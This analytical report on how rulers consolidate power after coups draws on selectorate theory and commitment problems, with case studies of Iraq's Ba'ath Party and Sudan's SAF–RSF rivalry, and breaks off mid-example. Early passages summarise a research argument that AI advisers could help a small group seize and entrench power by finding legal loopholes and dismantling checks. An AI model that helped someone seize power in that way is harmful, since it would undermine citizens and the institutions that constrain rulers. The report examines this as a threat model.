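# AI advice and the consolidation of power after a seizure: is the limit strategy or trust?

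## Keeping power after a seizure: supporters, payments and promises

A seizure of power means taking control of a state by force or by breaking its constitution. Army officers can seize power from a government, and a sitting leader can do it by removing the limits on his own office, which political scientists call a self-coup. In both cases, the people who helped the new ruler expect money, posts or protection in return. His rivals may still have the support of soldiers, party members or foreign allies, and people he did not choose still run the courts and ministries. Some rulers deal with all this and stay for decades, while others fall within months, sometimes overthrown by the colleagues who put them in power.

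Some AI researchers fear that very capable AI would make this stage easier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make this case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Much of their argument concerns AI that would replace soldiers and officials, so that a ruler would need no human supporters. They also argue, more narrowly, that AI advice would give a small group with exclusive access to the best systems "unprecedented cognitive resources for political strategy". A leader could use it to form valuable alliances, find legal loopholes and dismantle checks on his office while keeping his intentions deniable. In one of their scenarios, a head of state with this advantage wins landslide elections, takes selected opponents to court, invokes emergency powers and finally dissolves the legislature.

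The paper hedges this claim more than its others. An appendix says it is "not clear how much of an advantage" AI will have over humans in campaigning, deal-making and political strategy. The paper still treats the danger as serious enough to recommend that developers share such capabilities widely, so that no single actor holds them alone. How much a ruler would gain from better advice remains uncertain, and depends on what usually stops rulers from getting their way.

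### What advice can and cannot supply

An adviser can suggest options that a ruler has not thought of, forecast how a general or a judge would react to each, choose a time when opponents are divided, and draft a decree that will survive a legal challenge. An AI system might do all of this faster than any human staff, and for every ministry at once. This would help, because rulers do misread their generals, move too early, or provoke two enemies when they could have faced one.

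An adviser alone cannot make other people believe a ruler's promises. Suppose a ruler promises a colonel that he will keep his command. The colonel cares little about the wording and wants to know what the ruler will do in two years, when the ruler no longer needs him. Better advice does not settle that, and it may make the promise harder to believe, since the colonel can work out that the same adviser will one day tell the ruler when it is safe to drop him.

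Forethought lists persuasion among the capabilities that would help someone take power, and a persuasive enough machine might change the colonel's beliefs. But members of a ruling circle are probably harder to persuade than voters, because their careers and sometimes their lives are at stake, and they can watch what happens to their colleagues.

### Who a ruler has to pay

The best-known theory of how rulers buy support comes from the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, who set it out in full in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Its two main quantities already appear in *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001). The selectorate, S, is everyone who could in principle become one of the supporters a ruler depends on. The winning coalition, W, also called the ruling coalition,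 is the part of the selectorate whose backing he needs to stay in power. If enough of its members defect and he cannot quickly replace them, he loses power.

The two groups vary enormously in size. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate that chose his successor consisted of only 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union, nearly any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that this gave the leadership a ready supply of replacements for any disloyal member of the coalition.

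Rulers can reward people with public or private goods. Public goods, such as national defence, public health or the rule of law, benefit everyone in the country. Private goods, such as business advantages, jobs for relatives, personal protection from the law or permission to take bribes, go only to members of the ruler's coalition. Private goods work better the smaller the coalition is. Suppose a health programme costs 200 and is worth 1 to every citizen. In a country of a million people, its benefits total 1 million. But a ruler who answers to 50 supporters can give each of them 1 by funding the programme, or 4 by handing them the money. If he answered to 500 supporters, the money would bring each of them only 0.4, so the programme would please them more. According to the theory, under many political systems, policies that are good for the public are bad for the ruler's hold on power.

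Small coalitions also produce loyalty because their members fear exclusion. A supporter who defects to a challenger helps bring in a new government, which will pick its own coalition from the whole selectorate. If the coalition is small and the selectorate is large, any one defector is unlikely to be included. He therefore stays with the current ruler, even a bad one, and the ruler can pay him less. In a democracy the coalition is about half the selectorate, so defection carries far less risk and loyalty is weaker.

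*Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, uses simple algebra to show how much a ruler must pay supporters to stay in power. An incumbent and a challenger compete once, and public goods cost too much for either to offer. The challenger offers to divide the entire budget R among the W members of his future coalition, so each would get R/W. Each person in the selectorate of size S has only a W/S chance of being in that coalition, so the offer is worth (W/S) × (R/W) = R/S to a potential defector. The incumbent must match R/S for each of his W supporters, which costs (W/S) × R in total. With revenue of 1,000, a coalition of 50 and a selectorate of 5,000, the ruler survives by spending 10 and can keep the other 990.

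That bargain assumes, as the slides state, that if the incumbent survives, his present supporters are certain to keep their places. This may be roughly right for a ruler who has held power for twenty years. It looks much less safe for one who took power last month, because he was the challenger until then, and in this theory nobody can trust a challenger to keep the people who bring him in.

### Why new rulers face the most doubt

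Two of the theory's founders have since worked on this weakness. *Political Life Cycles*, by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (*Journal of Politics*, January 2026), starts from the observation that someone trying to take power accepts help from whoever offers it. The new leader finds out only afterwards which of these people she likes and trusts, and she replaces the rest as she identifies them. Meanwhile she assures all of them that they are safe, since a supporter who knew he would be replaced would be dangerous. The supporters understand this, so they discount her assurances.

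In the model, a supporter's risk of removal is highest at the start and then falls. As an invented example, suppose that half of the original coalition is unwelcome to the leader, and that she has a 50 percent chance in each period of identifying any given unwelcome member. The risk is then 25 percent in the first period, about 17 percent in the second, 10 percent in the third and under 6 percent in the fourth. Someone who has survived several rounds can be fairly confident that he belongs. New leaders therefore have to pay their supporters more. Melnick and colleagues report data from 165 countries that fit this pattern, though the effect of time in office is small compared with that of coalition size.

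Their historical examples include Kim Jong Un and Fidel Castro. Kim removed his uncle Jang Song-thaek, who had helped bring him to power, about a year after consolidating his position. Of the 21 ministers in Castro's first cabinet in 1959, two had gone by the end of that year and four more went in 1960. Castro's government also executed several of his closest associates from the revolution. Removing members of the ruling coalition by dismissal, exile, arrest or killing is usually called a purge.

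### What doubt costs: a worked illustration

The following example is original and uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. Its parts come from selectorate theory, but it doesn't reproduce any of the published models.

A ruler has revenue of 1,000 in each period. He needs 50 supporters out of a selectorate of 5,000. A payment one period from now is worth 0.9 of the same payment today (this is the discount factor). He pays each supporter z per period, and each supporter believes that he has a chance q of keeping his place from one period to the next. A supporter who loses his place gets nothing more. The value of a place, V, is then this period's payment plus the discounted chance of still holding the place next period:

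V = z + 0.9qV, which gives V = z / (1 − 0.9q).

A challenger now appears. He can empty the treasury and hand each of 50 defectors 20 at once. He cannot make a believable promise about the future, so a defector has only the ordinary W/S chance, 1 percent, of a lasting place afterwards. For simplicity, let a place under the challenger be worth the same V. A supporter stays loyal if

V ≥ 20 + 0.9 × (W/S) × V = 20 + 0.009V.

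Collecting terms gives V ≥ 20 / 0.991, or about 20.18. The ruler must make a place worth at least that much, so the smallest payment that keeps a supporter is z = 20.18 × (1 − 0.9q).

If supporters are sure of keeping their places, q is 1 and each payment is 20.18 × 0.1, or about 2.02, for a total of 101. If they think they have only an even chance of lasting from one period to the next, q is 0.5 and each payment is 20.18 × 0.55, or about 11.1, for a total of 555.

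| Chance of keeping a place each period | Payment to each supporter | Total bill | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.02 | 101 | 899 |
| 90% | 3.83 | 192 | 808 |
| 75% | 6.56 | 328 | 672 |
| 50% | 11.10 | 555 | 445 |
| 25% | 15.64 | 782 | 218 |
| 1% | 20.00 | 1,000 | 0 |

The bottom row shows the lowest level of trust at which the ruler can stay in power. Supporters there think they are no safer with him than they would be with a stranger, and it takes his whole revenue to keep them. If they trusted him any less, he could not afford to pay them enough to stay.

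Strategic skill has some value here. A ruler who does not know how nervous his supporters are might pay them 14 each, or 700 in all, to be safe. An adviser who could read their doubts exactly would tell him that 555 is enough, which saves 145 a period. No forecast can save him the remaining 454, the difference between 555 and 101, because that requires the supporters to change their minds about him. Redesigning the coalition helps very little. Doubling the selectorate to 10,000 lowers the bill from 555 to about 552.

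The example is exaggerated in some respects. It makes the up-front bribe certain, so the bill is ten times the 10 in the lecture slides even when supporters feel perfectly safe. It also leaves a dismissed supporter with nothing, though a general with his own regional following may do quite well under the next ruler. The gap between the bills for confident and doubtful supporters also narrows when supporters are impatient, because people who care little about the future care less about losing their places. With a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the bill rises from about 503 with full confidence to about 754 with even odds. Under all these changes, doubt about the future still makes loyalty more expensive today.

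### The commitment problem

With the same numbers, the ruler and his supporters could both gain from a different bargain. Suppose he offers each supporter 5 per period and a permanent place. If they believed him, a place would be worth 5 / 0.1 = 50, far more than the 20.18 he must match because of the challenger's offer. He would spend 250 per period instead of 555.

The bargain still fails, because once the challenger has gone, the ruler can give a supporter's place to a cousin, or stop paying and keep the money. The supporters can foresee this. If they put their chances of lasting at one half, the same payment of 5 makes a place worth only 5 / 0.55, about 9.1, and they take the challenger's 20. In a commitment problem like this one, a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it. This can happen even when no one is stupid or misinformed.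 Supporters' promises can also be hard to believe. A general who promises never to use his troops against the ruler, for example, may struggle to convince him.

A ruler can make up for missing trust with higher pay for a while, but high pay can itself alarm supporters. In Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), the record of a talk at Harvard, Bueno de Mesquita explains that supporters may accept generous payments at first as a sign of a leader's uncertainty. If the payments don't fall as the uncertainty clears, supporters should start to expect a purge, which gives them a reason to plot a coup.

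The economist Roger Myerson looked for a better remedy. The model by Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, has a leader who needs "captains" to defeat his rivals in battle. He can pay them only after he has won, out of the revenue of the state, and by then he is tempted not to. Myerson compares leaders according to what happens when they cheat someone:

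- An absolute leader deals with each captain separately. A cheated captain can withdraw his own help, but the others never learn of it.
- A leader with a weak court has captains who meet and talk. If he cheats one, all of them will abandon him when the next challenger arrives.
- A leader with a strong court has captains who can bring him down at once.

In Myerson's numerical example, the state yields revenue of 90. An absolute leader cannot credibly recruit anyone once his rivals have more than about 12 captains, and a leader with a weak court cannot once they have more than about 16. Leaders with strong courts each raise 30 captains. Against rivals with 30 captains, a ruler with a weak court who paid nobody and consumed the revenue until the next challenger arrived could expect 360 in present value, compared with at most about 109 if he honoured his debts. The captains can work this out,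 so they do not fight for him. A ruler with a strong court loses everything immediately if he cheats, so he does better to keep his promise, even though it costs him 83 percent of his revenue.

So the leader gains by giving his supporters the power to destroy him. Myerson's court is a commitment device, which makes a promise believable by making it impossible or damaging to break. Real power-sharing arrangements, which give a ruler's allies genuine influence over decisions, posts or armed force, can work the same way. They are also uncomfortable for the ruler, who may spend years trying to escape them. Forethought expects an AI adviser's skills to include quietly dismantling checks on power. Allies who knew that a ruler had such help would have more reason to doubt that any check on him would last.

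### Two limits

A ruler may fail to consolidate power, or succeed only at great cost, for two different reasons. One is the strategy limit, where others would have gone along with a better course but he missed it through ignorance, haste, vanity or poor information. The other is the trust limit, where a better outcome required others to rely on his word and they had good reason not to, whatever he chose.

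Two thought experiments help to show whether strategy or trust was the limit in a particular case. The first gives the ruler a flawless adviser but leaves his incentives and institutions as they were. The second removes the adviser and supposes that an outside power could have enforced every promise the ruler and his allies made to each other. If the adviser would have changed the outcome, that points to strategy, and if enforcement would have, that points to trust. In some cases, either one will have been enough to change the outcome. In others, neither may have been, because an economic collapse or a foreign army decided the matter.

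Historians can look for evidence of whether strategy or trust was the limit. Strategy is the more likely limit if the ruler dismissed a better plan that a colleague proposed at the time, or acted on a wrong estimate of his enemies' strength. Allies who refuse to disband their own troops, demand payment in advance, or plot against a ruler who is treating them well suggest that the limit was trust. Outcomes alone prove little, because a purge that ends in revolt may have been a mistake that frightened loyal men, or the correct response to men who were never going to be loyal.

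Commitment devices blur the line between strategy and trust, because someone has to think of them. If a ruler overlooked a workable device, his limit was strategy, and a cleverer adviser could have helped. If he knew of the device but refused it because it would have constrained him, or accepted it but nobody expected him to honour it, his limit was trust. Better advice from AI would therefore matter most to rulers who failed because they lacked a plan, and much less to those whose allies had heard the plan but did not believe them.

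## Iraq, 1963 to 1979: the first months and the timing of purges

The Ba'ath Party seized power in Iraq twice within six years. Its first government, formed after a coup on 8 February 1963, lasted nine months. After its second coup, on 17 July 1968, the party removed its two most dangerous partners within a fortnight and ruled until the American-led invasion of 2003. Several men took part in both seizures, so comparing the two can show what they did differently the second time, although the party and its opponents had also changed by then.

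### Nine months in 1963

The Ba'ath was a pan-Arab socialist party whose Iraqi branch answered to an all-Arab leadership in Damascus. In February 1963, Ba'athist and Arab nationalist officers overthrew Abd al-Karim Qasim, the general who had ruled Iraq since 1958. A council of ten officers and eight civilians took over. According to Sorby's *Iraq 1963* (2009), the council was so secretive that the Ministry of Finance reportedly did not know who its members were, and the council's secretary had to collect and distribute their salaries himself.

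The Ba'ath Party wanted an older, better-known head of state, so it gave the presidency to Abd al-Salam Arif, a nationalist officer outside the party, and expected him to be a figurehead. Ahmad Hasan al-Bakr, a Ba'athist brigadier, became prime minister. The party's Iraqi secretary, Ali Salih al-Sa'di, became interior minister, which made him responsible for the party militia, the National Guard. The Guard grew from about 5,000 men on the day of the coup to 21,000 in May and 34,000 by August. It took a leading part in a campaign against communists that claimed an estimated 3,000 victims.

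Al-Sa'di relied on the Guard because the party had little support in the regular army. Building it up alienated the army further, and Country Studies, a reference site, lists this among the causes of the government's fall. Senior officers demanded that he dissolve the Guard, but he refused. The Guard frightened the army but was too weak to defeat it. The party had meanwhile annoyed its own officers by giving many important army commands to outsiders, who often owed it nothing.

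The party was also divided. Al-Sa'di's wing wanted socialism at once, a more conservative wing gathered around Hazim Jawad and Talib Shabib, and al-Bakr tried to take a position between them. Sorby doubts that ideology mattered much to al-Sa'di, who lost the Interior Ministry in May and declared himself a Marxist in September, when he needed allies.

At a party conference on 11 November, al-Sa'di tried to expel his opponents. Jawad's faction and a group of officers took over the meeting, forced through a new leadership and put al-Sa'di and four colleagues on a military plane to Madrid. The Guard came out on the streets the next day. Michel Aflaq, the party's leader, flew in from Damascus to mediate, and the party then deported Jawad and Shabib as well. Aflaq and his fellow visitors suggested that they would now take charge of Iraqi affairs, which offended Ba'athists and everyone else. On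 18 November Arif, the supposed figurehead, ordered the army into Baghdad. Aircraft bombed the Guard's headquarters, and he had control within hours. The commanders who helped him included two Ba'athists, chief of staff Tahir Yahya and air force commander Hardan al-Tikriti.

Bad choices caused much of this damage, and some party members knew at the time that they were bad. Aflaq privately reprimanded the Iraqi leaders in April for "a policy of murder and torture". The Iraqi party command warned the ruling council about the Guard, but too late. Several ministers wanted to postpone socialist measures until the government was secure. The official programme of 15 March reflected their advice, but other party leaders kept issuing slogans that contradicted it. So the Ba'ath had sensible advice in 1963, but nobody in the party had enough authority to make the factions follow it.

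### Thirteen days in July 1968

By 1968 the party was smaller and more cohesive. Although partisan, the party's own account, *Revolutionary Iraq 1968-1973* (Marxists Internet Archive), reports that repression, despair and two splits drove out many leaders and members, and that an emergency congress elected a new Iraqi leadership in September 1966. The losses also removed people who had fought each other in 1963. According to Sorby, for instance, the leadership in Damascus expelled al-Sa'di, who then returned to Iraq and founded a rival party. Fanack's *The Baath Party Seizes Power* describes a fundamental reorganisation around al-Bakr.

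The government had also weakened. Arif died in a helicopter crash in April 1966, and his brother Abd al-Rahman, who Sorby says had a weaker personality, inherited a disunited military.

To reach the new president, the plotters needed Ibrahim Daud, who commanded the palace guard. Asharq Al-Awsat's *July 30* gives a later account by one of the plotters, Salah Omar al-Ali. Before telling Daud about the plan, al-Bakr asked him to swear on the Quran to keep it secret, above all from his friend Abd al-Razzaq Nayif, the deputy director of military intelligence. Daud told Nayif anyway. On 16 July, hours before the coup, a lieutenant brought al-Bakr a note in which Nayif said that he knew about the operation and wanted to help.

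The leaders feared that Nayif would expose them if they turned him down. They promised to make him prime minister and decided at the same meeting to get rid of him and Daud as soon as they could. Al-Ali and the party's official history agree on that, though in the official history Daud was the first to offer Nayif the post.

Nayif did not trust the party either. According to the Marxists Internet Archive text, once the president had surrendered, Nayif sent an officer to tell the Tenth Armoured Brigade, which supported the Ba'ath, that it did not need to come to Baghdad. The party's leaders had foreseen this and already told the brigade to ignore him.

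Al-Ali also recalls a hesitation that the official history omits. After the coup, he argued that Nayif had kept his side of the bargain, and that removing him would look like treachery so soon after the bloodshed of 1963. The others agreed to keep working with Nayif. A few days later, al-Bakr called an urgent meeting and reported that Nayif was recruiting officers against the party, not knowing that some of them were Ba'athists. "Act fast before he can undermine us," al-Bakr told them. On 30 July, party members seized Daud in Jordan, where he was inspecting Iraqi troops. In Baghdad, al-Ali and Saddam Hussein walked into al-Bakr's office with rifles and arrested Nayif. Daud went into exile in Spain and Nayif in Morocco.

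Several things had changed since 1963. Al-Bakr held the presidency himself instead of giving it to an outsider. The party had a loyal brigade close to the capital and did not depend on a militia that the army hated. Its leaders hid their intentions from their own members for thirteen days, and the members put up with a prime minister they detested, which the quarrelling party of 1963 could hardly have managed. The leaders also avoided bloodshed at first, because they remembered how the killings of 1963 had turned people against them. They were also lucky. Nayif could have reported the plot but did not, and the palace tanks were newer models than the party's trainees expected, so only one young man could start them.

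The Ba'ath and Nayif could not have made their partnership safe by promising not to remove each other. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) reviews a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which each member of a ruling group has some amount of power. Any subgroup stronger than the rest can eliminate the others and divide their share, but the survivors cannot commit to stopping there. Two partners of unequal power therefore never last, because the stronger removes the weaker. Three partners with powers of 3, 4 and 5 can last. The two weakest could remove the strongest, but the partner with 3 will refuse to help because he knows the partner with 4 would remove him next. The Ba'ath and Nayif were close to the two-partner case, since nobody else was strong enough to make either of them hesitate.

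### The slower removals

The party then purged its own officers. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews, 2023) names al-Bakr, Hardan al-Tikriti and Salih Mahdi Ammash as the main leaders of the 1968 coup. Al-Tikriti became defence minister and Ammash interior minister. Saddam quarrelled with al-Tikriti during 1969 and 1970 and convinced al-Bakr that al-Tikriti was planning a coup. The accusation must have been easy to believe, because al-Tikriti's air force had helped Arif in November 1963. Al-Bakr dismissed and later exiled al-Tikriti, who was assassinated in Kuwait. Ammash stayed in office only slightly longer before al-Bakr sent him abroad as an ambassador. After that, al-Bakr purged mainly civilians.

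Goldring and Matthews compare 289 members of 32 ruling bodies between 1948 and 2000, all in regimes that began with a coup. On average, rulers purged civilians more readily than soldiers and security chiefs, whom they needed against outside threats. But soldiers and security chiefs who had been leading plotters were more likely to be purged than those who had not. The Iraqi case fits the finding about plotters, but al-Bakr reversed the usual pattern by dealing with the soldiers first. *To Purge or Not to Purge* (2021), an earlier study by the same pair, similarly finds that the most likely victims are members of a regime's first generation, who have their own connections and a strong bargaining position.

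Many removals are undramatic, as Ammash's posting to an embassy was. Baturo and Olar (2026) conclude that autocrats survive by managing their colleagues in more mundane ways than accounts full of plots and violence suggest.

Al-Bakr replaced the officers with relatives and members of tribes from the Tikrit area, who Fanack reports received top posts because of their presumed loyalty. Saddam was one of these relatives, and in July 1979 he replaced al-Bakr as president. Mewis's *From an Intended Socialist Republic to Saddam's Dictatorship* treats this as the end of party rule and the start of rule by one man.

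Within days of taking office, Saddam announced that he had uncovered a conspiracy among the party's leaders. An official read out the names of the accused at a filmed party meeting, and guards led them out one by one. By most accounts, 68 people were accused and 22 were condemned to death. The regime tried them itself, so no independent court tested the evidence for a plot.

The purge of 1979 was much larger than the earlier removals, and it came after Saddam had spent a decade building up his position in the security services. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, notes that a leader needs firm control of the secret police to carry out a violent mass purge, so such purges usually show that he has already consolidated power. Saddam's victims had little chance of fighting back. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counts him among the few rulers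 who gradually gain so much power that their allies can no longer threaten them.

*Personalism and Purges*, which covers 109 autocracies from 1946 to 2008, found no tendency for personalist rulers, whom no colleague can check, to purge more than other dictators. Saddam's reputation might suggest otherwise, but perhaps a ruler who has already removed his rivals has fewer people left to fear.

### How soon rulers fall, and to whom

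Arif overthrew the Ba'ath in 1963 from inside the government, where most such threats come from. Svolik collected data on 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, and established how 303 of them fell. Regime insiders removed 205, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. These figures cover only leaders who fell, so they do not give a ruler's chance of falling in any particular year.

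Research on that yearly risk seems contradictory. John Londregan and Keith Poole found in 1990 that a successful coup raises the likelihood of another for up to six years, a pattern they called the coup trap. Sudduth found a seemingly opposite pattern in data on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. She estimates that rulers who took power in a coup have a low initial risk of losing power to another coup, but that this risk rises quickly. For rulers who came to power in other ways, the risk is highest at the beginning. For an otherwise typical ruler in either group, it stays within about 2.5 percent a year, and the advantage of coup-makers is statistically clear only in about their first three years.

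Both findings can be right. A country with a recent coup may be prone to more, while the latest man to succeed in one is safer for a short time. Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, add that the kind of coup matters. They estimate that leaders who forcibly replaced a whole regime, whether by coup, rebellion or uprising, are three to five times less likely to be forced from power than leaders who emerged from an irregular reshuffle within an existing ruling group. They argue that replacing a regime proves the strength of the new ruler's supporters, which deters outsiders who would have to defeat them. It does much less to deter assassins or colleagues, and its effect soon wears off.

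Zhu (2024), in *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, finds that leaders who enter by coup have a considerably higher risk of removal and much shorter tenures than leaders who extend their own power in a self-coup.

Statistics on leaders can miss the fall of the party that installed them, as happened to the Ba'ath in 1963. Arif was president both before and after 18 November, so a dataset that follows heads of state would record no loss of power that day, although the party that had made him president lost power. A ruler can therefore face low early risk while the people who installed him face high early risk.

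### Fear or opportunity

Sudduth argues that it makes little sense for a ruler to provoke the army when it is most dangerous, because officers can see a purge coming and act first. In Uganda, President Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Sharif dismissed General Musharraf while Musharraf was out of the country, and the army removed Sharif within 17 hours. A similar dismissal in Guinea-Bissau in 1998 set off a rebellion. Sudduth's argument contradicts the assumption of many scholars that rulers purge out of fear, and so try harder to remove officers who could lead a coup as a coup becomes more likely.

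Other scholars have argued that rulers can purge when their colleagues don't notice in time. Sudduth replies that most purges are public, often deliberately. Saddam used to announce the names of officers he suspected and have them executed in front of their colleagues.

Her own explanation is a two-period model. In the first period, the ruler chooses how hard to purge, c, and loses k if he purges at all. His officers see his choice and can launch a coup at once, which succeeds with probability p₁. If they wait, the purge reduces their strength in the second period from p₂ to p₂ / (1 + c). The ruler then has to offer them a large enough share of the spoils to keep them from attempting a coup. A successful coup is worth π to the officers, which is less than 1 because fighting is destructive.

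Officers put up with a purge as long as waiting is worth at least as much to them as attacking:

p₂π / (1 + c) ≥ p₁π, which means c ≤ p₂ / p₁ − 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coup would succeed with probability 0.1 today and 0.3 next year, and that π is 0.8. The officers will tolerate any purge up to c = 2, which would lower next year's probability to 0.1. The ruler can then satisfy them with a share of 0.08 instead of 0.24. He gains 0.16, so he will purge if the cost is no higher than that. If the probabilities are reversed, the officers attack at once whether or not he purges, so he avoids the cost by not purging.

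The ruler therefore purges when his officers are weak now but likely to recover. Sudduth argues that a successful coup creates this situation because it shows that enough armed men support the new ruler. Officers who might later join a plot hold back at first because they doubt that others would follow. As time passes, people learn less from the old coup about who supports whom, and plotting becomes easier again. Gaafar Nimeiri took power in Sudan in 1969 and dismissed three officers who had helped him. One of them attempted a coup, but other officers refused to join him, and loyal forces defeated him.

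To test this, Sudduth searched news reports for dismissals and demotions of people with access to armed force, including defence and interior ministers. She counted a removal as a purge if the person was a popular rival, a critic of the ruler's policies or a suspected plotter. She left out officers who had fought against the ruler during the coup. She graded each purge by the highest rank affected. Purges occurred in 320 of about 3,200 leader-years.

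Sudduth finds that rulers who came in by coup are most likely to purge at the start and become less likely to over time, while other rulers purge least at the start. The difference is statistically clear for roughly the first six years. It remains when she excludes purges of people tied to the previous government, so clearing out the old regime does not fully explain it. Purges are also more common, and reach higher ranks, when the estimated risk of a coup is low by the country's own standards. Her figures imply that the odds of a more serious purge go up by about 10 percent when that risk drops by one percentage point. The change in odds she reports is far larger because it is for a one-unit change in risk, which covers the whole range from no chance of a coup to certainty.

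These results only partly fit the account by Melnick and colleagues, in which every new leader starts out with unwelcome supporters and removes them early. The account describes coup-makers well, but rulers who came to power in other ways wait, at least before purging the army, possibly because they have not yet shown that they could survive its reaction.

### What selection could explain

Sudduth considers whether violent people are more likely to lead coups. If so, she argues, they should purge more throughout their rule, not just in the early years. This is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't rule out every selection problem.

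Only plotters with strong backing succeed, and a powerful coalition would make an early countercoup unlikely even if officers learned nothing from the original coup. Her data therefore cannot easily separate the effect of that information from the effect of the coalition's strength. Rulers who expect retaliation leave their generals alone, so the purges that took place are a poor guide to how dangerous the avoided ones would have been. Rulers still in office after five years are also a tougher group than all those who took power.

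In another check, she finds that rulers who have purged often are more likely to purge again. She takes this as evidence that early purges do not fall off merely because no rivals remain, but the same pattern would appear if some rulers were just readier to purge than others. Her measure of current coup risk is an estimate based partly on how the ruler took power and how long he has held it, so it is not a fully independent test. She also had to leave out ten countries with too little news coverage, including North Korea and Afghanistan, and secret purges may be most common in places like these.

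Her data begin too late to include the Iraqi events of July 1968, which support parts of all three explanations. Al-Bakr acted out of fear of Nayif, mainly of what Nayif could do once he had recruited more officers, as in Sudduth's model. Secrecy also mattered, since Nayif would hardly have gone to lunch at the palace that day if he had known the plan.

### Better strategy or fewer people to trust

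The strategy limit explains much of the Ba'ath's failure in 1963. A flawless adviser could have helped a great deal by steering the party away from choosing an outsider as president and from keeping a militia that turned the army against it, though its factions had already ignored good advice and might have ignored more. By 1968 the party had learned from that failure and planned clearly better, but it had not learned how to win its partners' trust or how to trust them. If an outside power had been able to enforce the bargain with Nayif, the arrests of 30 July would have been unnecessary. The purge of al-Tikriti would also have been unnecessary if he and al-Bakr could have bound themselves not to move against each other. Al-Bakr dealt with the trust limit by relying on fewer people, first his party and then a smaller circle from around Tikrit, which included the man who eventually replaced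 him.

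## Sudan, 2019 to 2023: a planned loss of power that led to war

Al-Bakr could arrest Nayif within two weeks because the Ba'ath had more soldiers to call on. In Sudan, the two commanders who took power in 2019 had forces of nearly equal strength, and neither could safely remove the other. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan led the regular army, the Sudanese Armed Forces (SAF). General Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, led the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF). They shared power for four years, carried out a coup together, and went to war in April 2023 while negotiating a merger of their forces.

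### Two armies in one government

Omar al-Bashir seized power in 1989 and ruled for thirty years. His regime set up the RSF to fight rebels in the western region of Darfur. Most of the RSF's core leaders came from Hemedti's family and tribe, according to *Sudan's Transition to War and the Limits of the UN's Good Offices* (Perthes, 2024). Volker Perthes headed the UN mission in Sudan from 2021 to 2023 and acknowledges that his involvement may colour his analysis.

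On 11 April 2019, after months of protests, Bashir's security forces removed him. Kurtz (2024), in *Power Relations in Sudan after the Fall of Bashir*, explains that the army, the intelligence service and the paramilitaries acted together to avoid fighting one another, which would have endangered all their privileges. They then tried to rule alone. In June they destroyed a protest camp in Khartoum and killed more than 120 people, but the demonstrations continued, and in August they agreed to share power with a civilian coalition. Burhan became chairman of the Sovereignty Council, the collective head of state, and Hemedti became his deputy. The agreement required Burhan to hand the chair to a civilian after 21 months, though a later peace deal with rebel groups restarted that period.

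Burhan and Hemedti overthrew the civilian government on 25 October 2021, before any handover took place. They could not turn the coup into a stable regime. Protests continued, foreign governments applied pressure, and no united political force would serve as a front for the military. By the summer of 2022, the generals had agreed to give up power to civilians.

Kurtz argues that the coup also deepened the rivalry between the army and the RSF, because they sought support from opposing groups. The army relied on Islamists loyal to Bashir. The RSF used democratic language to win over political parties that saw those Islamists as their main opponents.

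### The merger

On 5 December 2022 the security forces and civilian groups signed a framework agreement. ACLED's *Situation Update* (2023) describes a two-year transition, ending in elections, in which the military would give up power. The RSF would become part of the army, but the signatories left the details of this and four other difficult issues for later.

A spokesman for one of the civilian signatories told Africanews (2023) that the army wanted the merger to take two years and the RSF wanted ten. According to The New Arab's *The deadly power struggle between Sudan's rival generals*, Perthes proposed five years, and both generals rejected it. On 29 March the army walked out of the closing session of a workshop on security reform. The next day the RSF declared that it was firmly committed to a single army (Sudan Tribune, *RSF declare firm commitment to the formation of single army in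 Sudan*, 2023). The army's spokesman refused to sign a final deal without a clear schedule. "We cannot make an agreement when there are two armies in the country," he said (Radio Dabanga, *Signing of Sudan's Final Agreement postponed over SAF-RSF differences*).

They also disagreed about who would be in charge. Africanews' *Sudan fails to meet deadline to form civilian govt* (2023) quotes Yassir Arman, a civilian politician involved in the talks, as saying that the dispute concerned the "command and control" of the committee overseeing the reorganisation. According to the same article, the parties twice failed to sign an agreement and then missed their 11 April deadline for naming a civilian prime minister.

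Some informed observers thought the danger had passed. XCEPT's *A critical juncture for Sudan's democratic transition*, written shortly before the deadline, noted the heavy military presence in Khartoum but judged that preliminary agreements had calmed fears of a clash. Fighting began in Khartoum on the morning of 15 April. The army and the RSF accuse each other of attacking first, and Kurtz attributes the outbreak to an escalation spiral.

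*Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* (Hendawi, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 the RSF was making small gains in the south-east and the army was advancing slowly in the west. The war has displaced more than 14 million people. Burhan has repeatedly rejected ceasefire proposals, according to The National's *Talks with RSF on transition to civilian rule in Sudan* (2026).

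### Why a weakening side may fight early

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is usually some division that both would prefer to fighting. Many scholars say the sides fail to find it because each misjudges the other's strength or resolve. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that war can break out even when both sides know everything about each other, if one is about to become much stronger.

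Here is how this could apply to Sudan, using numbers invented for this report. Suppose that control of the state is worth 100 and that a war would destroy 20, leaving 80 for the winner. The RSF would have a 0.45 probability of winning a war fought before the merger, but only 0.15 afterward, when its units would be scattered through the army.

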